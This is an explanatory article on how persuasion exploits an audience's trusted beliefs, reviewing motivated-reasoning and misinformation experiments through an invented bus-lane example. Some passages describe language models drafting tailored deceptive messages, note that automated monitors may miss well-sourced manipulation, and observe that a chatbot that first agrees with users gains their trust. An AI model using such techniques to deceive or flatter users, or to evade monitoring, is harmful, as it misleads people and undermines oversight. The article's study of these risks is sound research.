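# AI persuasion that builds on what its audience already trusts, and why it may escape scrutiny

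## What does it mean for persuasion to exploit beliefs the audience already trusts?

People judge a new claim partly by how well it fits their beliefs, their values and the sources they trust. Someone spreading a falsehood can exploit this either by choosing a false claim the audience half expects or by arguing for an unexpected one from sources and principles the audience trusts. Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people check such falsehoods less, believe them more and give them up less readily. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken up the same questions now that chatbots can write the arguments.

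In an invented example, a resident writes on a town's online forum that the new bus lanes on Mill Road have made the air outside the primary school dirtier, and that the council is hiding the measurements. Both claims are false, because the air has not changed and the council publishes its readings every month.

One reader drives along Mill Road every day, opposed the lanes and thinks the council keeps things from people. The queues have grown longer and idling engines give off fumes, so the post adds little to what she would have guessed, and she will probably believe it. She may forward it to a group of other drivers, who have no more reason than she had to look for the readings. Another reader, who campaigned for the lanes, is likely to want to know who took the measurements, when, and how the writer got them. He may open the council's page and find the readings there, or he may decide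 that the writer is a crank and scroll on.

Scrutiny here means any step that could expose a false claim, such as a reader's doubt, a search for the source, a challenge from someone else, a fact-check, or review by an automated monitor. A reader who scrolls past a false post because its claim is unwelcome has not scrutinized it. He has reached the right answer without checking anything, and he would have dismissed the post just as fast had it been true.

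### The terms

For the driver, the post is a congenial claim, one that fits what its audience already believes, values or trusts. For the campaigner, it is a contrarian claim, one that contradicts those things. Both terms describe how a claim fits an audience's views, not whether it is true. A correction reverses the labels, so when the council replies with its real figures, the driver receives the contrarian claim. Zhou and Shen (2024), in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, likewise treat misinformation as a message that agrees with its believers' attitudes and the correction as one that goes against them.

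Disinformation is false or misleading content spread in order to mislead. The European Commission also counts content spread for economic or political gain, and it keeps the word "misinformation" for content shared without harmful intent. Zhou and Shen use misinformation as the wider term, which includes disinformation, because intent is often hard to detect. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) likewise warns that telling deliberate from inadvertent deception can be impossible. If the resident made up the measurements, the post is disinformation, but when the driver forwards it unchanged in good faith, she spreads misinformation. Misinformation in the wider sense suits the study of belief better, because readers respond to the words and seldom know the motive.

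Persuasion is any communication meant to change beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. They count deception as a form of manipulation, so an invented measurement qualifies even if the message around it is calm and well argued. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes similarly between persuasion, which can rely on reasons a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often operates covertly and bypasses deliberation.

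*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that exactly where that line runs is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to draw. If "getting round" reason means skipping it altogether, the definition covers the popular idea of subliminal advertising but very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation. If it means any influence that isn't strictly rational, dressing up for a job interview counts. If it means hidden influence, the definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, because their targets usually see what is going on. The entry does find some merit in the hidden-influence view, for a reason that bears on the Mill Road case. A person who knows that somebody is trying to influence her, but misreads why, may not consider whether to resist.

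Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a chosen answer, and argued that each goal influences which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a problem. Summaries tend to omit her point that people who want a conclusion still try to assemble a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They do not notice that their search for reasons was one-sided. If Kunda is right, a persuader who supplies a ready-made justification leaves people with less of the justification to build themselves.

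A person can also favour a congenial claim without being swayed by a wish that it were true. Her prior, meaning how probable she thinks a claim is before she receives new evidence, may already be high. The driver has watched the queues grow, and someone with no stake in the lanes might also find the post plausible after watching the same queues. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s raised this objection to the whole field, arguing that every finding that seemed to show wishful thinking could equally reflect prior beliefs. The objection still applies to many of the experiments on congenial claims.

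The last term, the continued-influence effect, is the lasting influence of a false claim on a person's reasoning after somebody has corrected it. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test. Participants read a news-style account of an event such as a fire, including a detail that someone lit it deliberately. Some then read a retraction of that detail. Afterwards, everyone answers questions that don't mention arson directly, such as whether it would be appropriate to punish someone for the fire. A participant who remembers the retraction but still reasons as if there were an arsonist shows the effect. Participants have no stake in the fire, and *You don't have to tell a story!* stresses that the effect appears even when people have no motive to reject the correction. The effect is therefore distinct from motivated reasoning,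 though the two could add up when the false detail also fits what people want to believe.

### Two routes

A persuader can exploit trusted beliefs in two ways, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

On the first route, the false conclusion itself matches what the audience already believes, as the post about Mill Road does for the driver. The DISARM Foundation maintains a shared vocabulary for describing influence operations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency and diplomatic service have endorsed its use. One entry, *T0003 "Leverage Existing Narratives"*, describes campaigns that frame false claims within the "baseline stories" of a target audience. The entry also states that an audience will ignore information that does not fit its stories. That is too strong, because the campaigner may look harder at the post when it does not fit. *AI-Generated Disinformation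 in the UK* (2026) records AI-generated content suggesting that the British government was about to ban people from taking more than two flights a year, which would not surprise someone who already expects climate policy to end in rationing.

The second route uses trusted material to argue for a new or unwelcome conclusion. Suppose the resident wants to turn the campaigner against the lanes. Telling him that the lanes were a mistake will not work, so the resident writes as a member of a parents' clean-air group, cites a university's roadside sensors, and begins with a principle the campaigner firmly holds, that children's lungs matter more than anyone's convenience. The resident then claims that traffic now idles at the school gates and that the lanes must go. The conclusion is still false and still unwelcome to the campaigner, but everything leading up to it is familiar to him.

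Persuasion can exploit an audience's trust in sources, premises or values. A source may be forged, a real university may be credited with a finding it never made, or someone may have taken over a trusted outlet. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0100* covers the infiltration or repurposing of news outlets, research publications and blogs that an audience already relies on. The premises may all be true and still mislead because of what the writer leaves out, a practice known as paltering. An argument may also start from a value the audience shares, such as a campaigner's sincere commitment to putting children's health first, which a fact-checker can't refute because it isn't a factual claim.

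Social judgment theory, which Zhou and Shen review, offers one reason this route might work. The theory divides the possible positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those he rejects and those on which he is uncommitted. It predicts that a message moves him most when it argues for a position as far as possible from his own without entering the range he rejects. The campaigner would reject "Remove the lanes" but probably not "Ask for an independent study of the air at the school", so a patient persuader could start with the study.

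Whether the second route is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win religious voters. The voters reason well. They care about a candidate's faith, hear what sounds like evidence of it, and vote accordingly. The candidate needs them to draw that inference. Gorin concludes that he still manipulates them, and argues that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. One could object that the candidate's fault is insincerity rather than manipulation. But the case still shows that anyone who looks only for emotional pressure or faulty logic will miss a well-argued message that rests on a false premise or a false identity.

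### Where a false claim can be caught

The Mill Road claim could fail at six points between its first reader and its last. At each point, there is a separate reason to suspect that trusted beliefs help the claim succeed, and sometimes also a reason to suspect that they hinder it.

1. The reader's own doubt. The driver would have to sense, while reading, that something is off. The hypothesis is that people doubt congenial claims less, which experiments on selective scrutiny test directly.
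2. A check of the source. Doubt alone settles nothing until somebody opens the link or asks who took the measurements. A reader may skip this because the conclusion pleases her (the first route) or because the name of a university satisfies him (the second). Where an influence operation has taken over the source, even a reader who checks it may come away reassured.
3. A challenge from other people. This depends less on the reader than on the company she keeps. In a group made up of drivers, perhaps nobody objects. On the open forum, one campaigner with a link to the council's page might be enough.
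4. Professional fact-checking. Fact-checkers need not share the audience's beliefs, so a claim that is congenial to its readers may be nothing of the sort to them. A claim that people like to share may also come to their notice sooner.
5. Automated monitoring. Software on a platform, or at an AI company, scans text for false or manipulative content. It has no stake in bus lanes, and motivated reasoning cannot explain its misses. The difficulty is of another kind: Bengio and colleagues point out that monitoring for manipulation requires both a workable definition of manipulation and access to what the AI system wrote. A message built from reputable sources and decent values may give such software little to flag.
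6. Later correction. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have met it, usually with an explanation of why it is false. Here the continued-influence effect comes in for everyone, and *Processing political misinformation* proposes that it becomes a greater problem when the falsehood suits a person's worldview and the correction does not.

The claim that congenial falsehoods escape scrutiny thus combines at least six hypotheses, some of which may hold while others fail. Weak scrutiny at one point does not determine how many people end up misled. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half the readers of a contrarian falsehood doubt it from the start, and a fact-check later convinces 10% of the rest. Then 45% of readers (0.5 × 0.9) stay misled. Now suppose that only 30% of readers doubt a congenial falsehood, but it spreads so far that fact-checkers check it thoroughly and convince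 40% of the rest. Then 42% (0.7 × 0.6) stay misled, slightly fewer than before, even though more readers believed the falsehood at first. If the fact-check had convinced only 10% of them, 63% of readers would have stayed misled.

AI reduces the work this kind of persuasion takes. The resident had to think up the clean-air group, find a plausible university and guess which principle would move the campaigner. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can draft that message in seconds, write a different one for the driver, and answer when the campaigner objects that the wind usually blows the other way. It can also keep producing apparent facts for as long as he keeps objecting. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises the possibility that a large volume of apparent facts persuades about as well for false claims as for true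 ones, which experiments on AI persuasion test. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, but that obstacle shrinks when people come to the chatbot themselves, as hundreds of millions now do. Neighbours and fact-checkers also can't see a private conversation, so the only checks left are the campaigner's own doubt, any sources he opens, and any monitor the company runs.

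## Why do people check agreeable claims less?

The driver who believed the post about Mill Road did not doubt it or look for the council's readings, so she missed two chances to catch the error. Motivated reasoning could explain this, and so could a high prior. Experiments since the 1970s have established fairly well that people test agreeable claims less strictly, but researchers have had far more trouble working out which explanation is right.

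### Tougher tests for unwelcome claims

The best-known experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48, half of them firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study's method was to follow murder rates over time, and the other's was to compare states. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding always had the better design. The students then rated how well each study had been carried out, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3.

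Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same split. Supporters rated the two studies 4.0 and 0.8, and opponents rated them −0.6 and 2.3.

The Stanford students first saw only a card with a study's result. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards it after the pro-deterrence result and away from it after the other. The two groups moved in opposite directions only after they had read about the studies' methods and critics' objections. By then, supporters reported that the two studies together had moved them 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Both studies had flaws, and the students seem to have held them mainly against the study they disliked.

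The finding that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up badly, although later writers have often cited the experiment as proof of it. Lord and colleagues had no control group and relied on the students' own judgments of how far their views had shifted. According to Guess and Coppock, replications that measured opinions before and after the reading have not found this polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence, so a reader can rate an unwelcome study poorly and still learn from it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that some people, but not many, do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

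Ditto and Lopez (1992) measured how much checking people do, which ratings don't show. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts an experiment in which the researchers told volunteers that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, which was good news for volunteers who believed that a change meant illness and bad news for those who believed that it meant health. The volunteers with bad news watched the strip for longer before they accepted the result, and they were more likely to test themselves again. In another of the experiments, people turned over cards to learn about a student, and their bias lay in when they stopped looking. As Decision Science News describes it, those who liked him kept turning in the hope of finding something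 nice to say, while those who disliked him gave up after a few cards.

People who spend longer checking a claim may still not look for the right evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested whether people also reason better about claims they dislike. The Wason task is a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards show E, K, 4 and 7. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. People tend to pick the 4, which can't break the rule, and to forget the 7. Usually only about one in five people gets it right.

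Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested a rule about a group of monks and rabbis by choosing from four cards, which read low lability, high lability, early death and late death. For some students the rule was that everyone low in lability had died early, and for others it was that everyone high in lability had. When the rule implied an early death for the student's own type, 46% chose the two correct cards, compared with 10% of the other students. Another 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". Of those facing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose the correct cards, compared with 16% of everyone else. In both experiments, nearly all the difference came from the card that people usually forget,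 which could show the rule to be false.

The samples are small, and only 13 students in the lability experiment solved the puzzle. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the threatened students had become better at logic. They think the students felt that the rule couldn't be right and looked for the exception. Gilovich had earlier written that people ask "Can I believe this?" about an agreeable claim and "Must I believe this?" about a disagreeable one. This favors the agreeable claim, because people can find some support for almost anything and some fault with almost anything. The council's monthly readings in the Mill Road case are like the card that people neglect to turn over, and the campaigner is the reader more likely to think of checking them.

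Political arguments produce a similar pattern, though the extra effort is slight. In two experiments reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), a total of 262 students rated arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action. They were told repeatedly to set their feelings aside, and a computer timed them without their knowledge. On average they spent one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly, the gap was four to seven seconds, or 25–50% of the reading time. The least knowledgeable students with weak views instead spent longer on arguments they agreed with.

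The students in the second experiment also wrote down their thoughts, which Taber and Lodge sorted using a scheme from Edwards and Smith (1996). Unwelcome arguments drew more thoughts, nearly all of them hostile. Thinking up objections is only a weak form of scrutiny, since a quick-witted reader can do the same with a true claim.

In another part of the experiments, the students chose which arguments to read. A screen offered sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the party or campaign group behind it, and students could open eight. Politically knowledgeable students took 70–75% of theirs from their own side. A knowledgeable opponent of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from groups on the other side. People who closely criticise opposing arguments may therefore seldom read one, and they check the agreeable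 arguments they do read less closely.

When people check a claim less because they agree with it, they can miss bad logic. For example, someone might argue that every street with long queues has dirty air, Mill Road has dirty air, and therefore Mill Road has long queues. Anyone who drives there will believe the conclusion, but it doesn't follow, because the air could be dirty for some other reason. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In three experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

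Evans and colleagues considered the explanation that people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. This fits their finding that believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than valid ones. But it can't fully explain the results, because people still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, so some of them must have looked at the logic. The subject matter is relevant to the dispute over motives, because some of the arguments were about things like police dogs and cigarettes, and it's hard to see what most participants stood to gain from a conclusion about police dogs.

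### Does skill with numbers help?

Being good at handling evidence may not help people catch agreeable falsehoods, a troubling possibility raised by *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The study gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a worked version of the puzzle. Among cities that had gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people focus on the 223 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better.

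Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which the usual shortcuts give the wrong answer. In the gun-ban version, they swapped the column headings so that the right answer was "crime went down" for some participants and "crime went up" for others. The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a trial of a skin cream. Overall, 59% of participants got the puzzle wrong. With the skin cream, people who scored well on a numeracy test did better, and politics made no difference. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted it, and for people with high numeracy the gap was 45 points.

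Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people save their effort for results that conflict with their views. If a numerate liberal glances at the table and thinks the ban cut crime, she stops there, even if she has misread it. If the ban seems to have raised crime, she looks again, does the division and finds the mistake. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people reason this way because one person's opinion about gun laws has no effect on the crime rate, but the wrong opinion can lose her the trust of friends and colleagues, so protecting her place in the group matters more to her than reading the table correctly.

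Later studies have cast doubt on the claim about numeracy. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people favoured agreeable answers, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no sign that party affiliation affected how they read them.

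In the most thorough test, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans. The original researchers had blamed earlier failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues confirmed with one of them beforehand that this panel was suitable. The test covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited them, and they showed essentially no more partisan bias than less numerate people. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate were if anything more biased, with a gap of 19 points compared with no significant gap among the more numerate. Among the earlier attempts that Stagnaro and colleagues listed, one independent team had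 reproduced the effect, six papers had failed to, and three had mixed results.

They also found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Being good with numbers neither removed nor widened this gap. So people do read evidence differently when they like its conclusion, but there is only weak evidence that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves.

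### Lighter checking without a motive

A shopkeeper counts the till and finds £400 more than the receipts account for. She would be delighted to have the extra money, but she counts again. A miscount is more likely than a windfall, so the surprising total is a reason to recheck even though she welcomes it. If the total had matched the receipts, she would have gone home without recounting, even though a miscount can also produce a matching total.

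The results of the card and table puzzles may have the same explanation. Dawson and colleagues cite experiments by Pollard and Evans in which people did better at the Wason task when earlier practice had taught them to suspect that the rule was false. The improvement was modest, but it occurred even though the rule didn't imply that participants would die early.

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Under this rule, the odds on a claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief and one below 1 lowers it, so two people who agree on the ratio must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern,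 Chang and Kemp, 2014) examines when honest reasoners might disagree on the ratio.

In the simplest case that Jern and colleagues give, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. Neither has reasoned badly. Jern and colleagues proved that such disagreement can arise only when another unknown, such as who is playing white, affects the evidence in some way other than through the claim itself. A source's reliability is an unknown of this kind.

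### A worked example

Suppose a local news page that the driver and the campaigner have never seen before reports that the bus lanes have made the air dirtier. Before reading the report, the driver gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and the campaigner gives it 0.2. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the page is reliable. A reliable page reports correctly 90% of the time. An unreliable page makes the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true.

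If the claim is true, a reliable page would make it with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The two kinds of page are equally likely, so the average is 0.7. If the claim is false, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, and the average is 0.3. The driver and the campaigner agree on all of this and differ only in what they believed beforehand.

Before the report appeared, the driver saw a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance that the claim was true and would be reported, and a 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 chance that it was false and would be reported. Only those two possibilities remain, so her probability for the claim is now 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

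The claim also changes how much she trusts the page. Given what she believed, a reliable page would have made this claim with probability (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Her trust therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 0.60. The campaigner's trust falls because, given what he believed, a reliable page would have made the claim with probability only 0.26.

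| | Driver | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim before the report | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the claim after the report | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Probability that the page is reliable, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the page is reliable, after | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the page's next claim, on a subject where the reader starts at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Chance that a conclusive check would overturn the reader's verdict on the first claim | 10% | 37% |

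The page might next claim that the council plans to close a library, and neither reader has a view on that. By the driver's estimate, the page would report a closure with probability (0.60 × 0.9) + (0.40 × 0.5) = 0.74 if it were planned, and 0.26 if it were not. Starting from even odds, she ends at 0.74 and the campaigner, by the same steps, at 0.64. The page has more influence over her on libraries because it agreed with her about bus lanes, though she never found out whether it was right about them. The same arithmetic would make a user more likely to believe a chatbot that begins by agreeing with them, and the driver less likely to believe a fact-checker who tells her she is wrong.

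The last row of the table shows how much a check is worth to each reader. Before the report, both had the same reason to look up the council's figures, because each saw a 20% chance of being wrong. The report halved that chance for the driver and nearly doubled it for the campaigner. Suppose that looking up the figures takes five minutes, and that each reader would spend half an hour to correct a mistaken belief about the lanes. They then make different decisions without letting a wish affect the calculation. A check is worth about three minutes to the driver (10% of thirty), so she doesn't bother, and about eleven minutes to the campaigner, so he opens the council's page.

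The driver's calculation depends on what she assumes about unreliable pages. In the example, an unreliable page makes the claim at random, but a persuader who knows his audience doesn't. Suppose instead that an unreliable page always tells the driver what she already expects to hear, so it makes the claim with probability 1 whether or not the claim is true. Her belief in the claim still rises slightly, to 0.87, but her trust in the page *falls* to 0.43, because flatterers say agreeable things more often than honest reporters do. Checking agreeable claims less is sensible when the source is careless but risky when it has chosen its claims to suit her, and she can't tell from the post alone which kind of source she is facing.

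Sources have good reason to choose their claims this way. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, models readers who cannot observe a news outlet's quality and so judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy then gains by slanting its reports towards those beliefs, even if its readers want only the truth. The incentive weakens when readers are likely to learn afterwards what really happened, but few drivers on Mill Road will ever learn for certain how the lanes affected the air.

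In the worked example, both readers moved towards the claim, and only their opinions of the page diverged. With a small change to the example, their beliefs about the claim diverge too, even though both readers still follow Bayes' rule. Suppose an unreliable page is wrong 90% of the time, and the driver initially gives this page a 0.7 probability of being reliable, while the campaigner gives it only 0.3. The same report then raises the driver's belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.89 and lowers the campaigner's from 0.20 to 0.11.

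Jern and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain the death-penalty experiment. Suppose students believed that researchers tend to find what they expect to find, and that most researchers disagreed with them. A supporter of the death penalty would then discount a study that found no deterrence, since researchers would have reported that anyway, but take seriously one that found deterrence when its researchers had expected none. An opponent would reason the same way in reverse. This explanation fits poorly with how Lord and colleagues chose their participants. Their screening survey asked whether existing research supported the student's view, and they picked students whose answers all pointed the same way. Students who thought the research supported them probably didn't think most researchers disagreed with them. Jern and colleagues also offer a second explanation, and in the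 simulations in their earlier *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), divergence was fairly common in the class of models they considered, though a model that permits divergence doesn't show that anyone reasoned that way.

The probabilistic account also has difficulty when people can predict the divergence. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. If the driver knows that an even-handed debate about bus lanes will make her surer of her own side, she should be surer already. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up the standard assumptions.

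### Wanting and expecting

People tend to believe what they would like to be true, so an experiment that makes a claim less welcome usually makes it less plausible to them too. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this undermines the two most common designs. In one, researchers tell participants that the same methods led to either an agreeable or a disagreeable conclusion, as in the death-penalty experiment. Changing the conclusion changes how much participants want the study to be right, but it also changes how surprising the result is, and a surprising result is a fair reason to suspect the method. In the other, researchers attribute the same information to either the participant's own party or its opponents, which changes both the influence of party loyalty and how credible the source seems.

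Random assignment doesn't always solve the problem. Ditto and Lopez decided by chance who would get bad news from the strip of paper. But most young people who feel well have good reason to think they don't have a dangerous enzyme deficiency, so the bad news was also less likely to be true. Even a volunteer with no fear of illness could have waited longer for the strip to change.

The lability puzzle comes closer to isolating a motive. Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about whether strong emotions shortened the lives of monks and rabbis, and whether the rule threatened a student depended on which version she happened to get. A healthy student might still have thought it unlikely that people of her type die young, but that hunch seems too weak to raise the success rate from 10% to 46%. The result is some of the best evidence that wishes matter, though it comes from only 44 people.

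Stagnaro and colleagues measured what participants already believed about each policy. Adjusting for those beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically agreeable answer only from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points. A match with prior belief separately added about 6 points. Taken at face value, both explanations are partly right. The remaining 8 points might not all be motive, because survey answers measure belief only roughly and the adjustment will have missed some of the difference in belief. The adjustment could also understate the role of motive. The driver may think the lanes worsen air pollution because she has resented them since they opened. Her wish to believe it would then have raised her prior years ago, and a researcher who adjusts for that prior would count the wish's effect as belief.

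A clearer test would use claims that people want to be true but do not expect to be, or expect but do not want. Examples are the shopkeeper's extra £400 and a report of victory to a supporter whose team has lost its last ten matches. The supporter should accept the report unchecked if checking depends on what people want, but look up the score if it depends on what they expect. Another test would measure people's beliefs first and then randomly assign them a stake in one answer, such as a small payment if a particular claim turns out to be true. Any resulting difference in checking could not come from their earlier beliefs.

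Paying people to be right would not settle whether wishful thinking makes them check agreeable claims less. Kunda reports that people who are motivated to be accurate attend more carefully and think harder. If payment closed the gap between agreeable and disagreeable claims, wishful thinking could explain the result, but so could the driver's sums. Once a correct belief is worth an hour to her rather than half an hour, a five-minute check is worth nearly six minutes, so she too will open the council's page. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists the role of prior beliefs among the field's open questions.

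## Are false claims harder to spot when they fit the reader's politics?

People generally believe more false headlines when the headlines suit their politics, because they are readier to call such headlines true whether or not they are. Researchers have tested this by showing people a mix of true and false headlines, some favouring their own party and some the other, and asking which are true. If people check agreeable claims less strictly, they should be worse at telling true from false when the headlines favour their party, but they generally do about equally well in both cases.

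### Two ways to believe a falsehood

A reader who believes a false headline may be bad at telling false headlines from true ones, or she may be inclined to call headlines true. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to her, and that she calls it true if its plausibility passes some threshold. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but some false ones seem plausible too, so she will make mistakes wherever she sets the threshold. Discernment is how much more plausible true headlines seem to her, on average, than false ones. Acceptance bias is a low threshold, which leads her to believe more false headlines but reject fewer true ones.

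Researchers estimate both quantities from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true headlines that she calls true, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false headlines that she calls true. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first formula measures discernment, and a d′ of zero means the reader is guessing. The second measures her threshold. A positive c means she leans towards answering "false", and a negative c towards "true".

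Suppose that when headlines fit a reader's politics, she rates 80% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones as true. When headlines go against her politics, those figures are 60% and 23%.

| | Congenial | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines she calls true (H) | 80% | 60% |
| False headlines she calls true (FA) | 45% | 23% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(FA) | −0.13 | −0.74 |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
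| Threshold (c) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| Correct answers if half the headlines are false | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct answers if one headline in ten is false | 77.5% | 61.7% |

Her discernment is about 1.0 in both cases, yet she believes nearly twice as many falsehoods when they fit her politics. A researcher who counted only the falsehoods she believed would conclude that congenial ones are harder for her to spot, whereas her share of correct answers alone, with half the headlines false, would suggest that politics makes almost no difference.

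The last row of the table shows that a low threshold can be sensible. When nine headlines in ten are true, the reader does much better on congenial news because she accepts more of the true items. A persuader who slips an occasional falsehood into mostly accurate congenial news exploits a habit that otherwise serves her well.

People could judge headlines that fit their politics as accurately as other headlines while scrutinizing them less. They may know more about the issues their own side cares about, which would help them spot false claims and could make up for checking less. A headline test also ends when readers answer, so it can't show whether they would have gone on to check the source.

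### What the pooled experiments found

The largest review, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), combined 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations.

Most of the articles supplied average ratings rather than individual answers, so Pfänder and Altay couldn't calculate d′ and c for all of them. Instead, they measured discernment as the gap between the average ratings of true and false news. They measured "skepticism bias" as people's error on true news minus their error on false news. The invented reader wrongly rejects 20% of true congenial headlines and wrongly accepts 45% of false ones, so her skepticism bias for congenial headlines is −25 percentage points. She wrongly rejects 40% of true contrarian headlines and wrongly accepts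 23% of false ones, so her bias for those is +17 points.

Fourteen of the articles compared political news that fit the reader's politics with political news that went against them. Political fit had no significant effect on discernment (a difference of 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.17). It had a large effect on scepticism, which was 0.78 standard deviations higher for news that went against the reader's politics (0.62 to 0.94).

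For *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments, which let them apply signal detection theory directly. Participants were right about 68% of the time and had no overall bias towards answering "true" or "false". Headlines that fit their politics made them more inclined to answer "true", but the effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones was too small to distinguish from zero.

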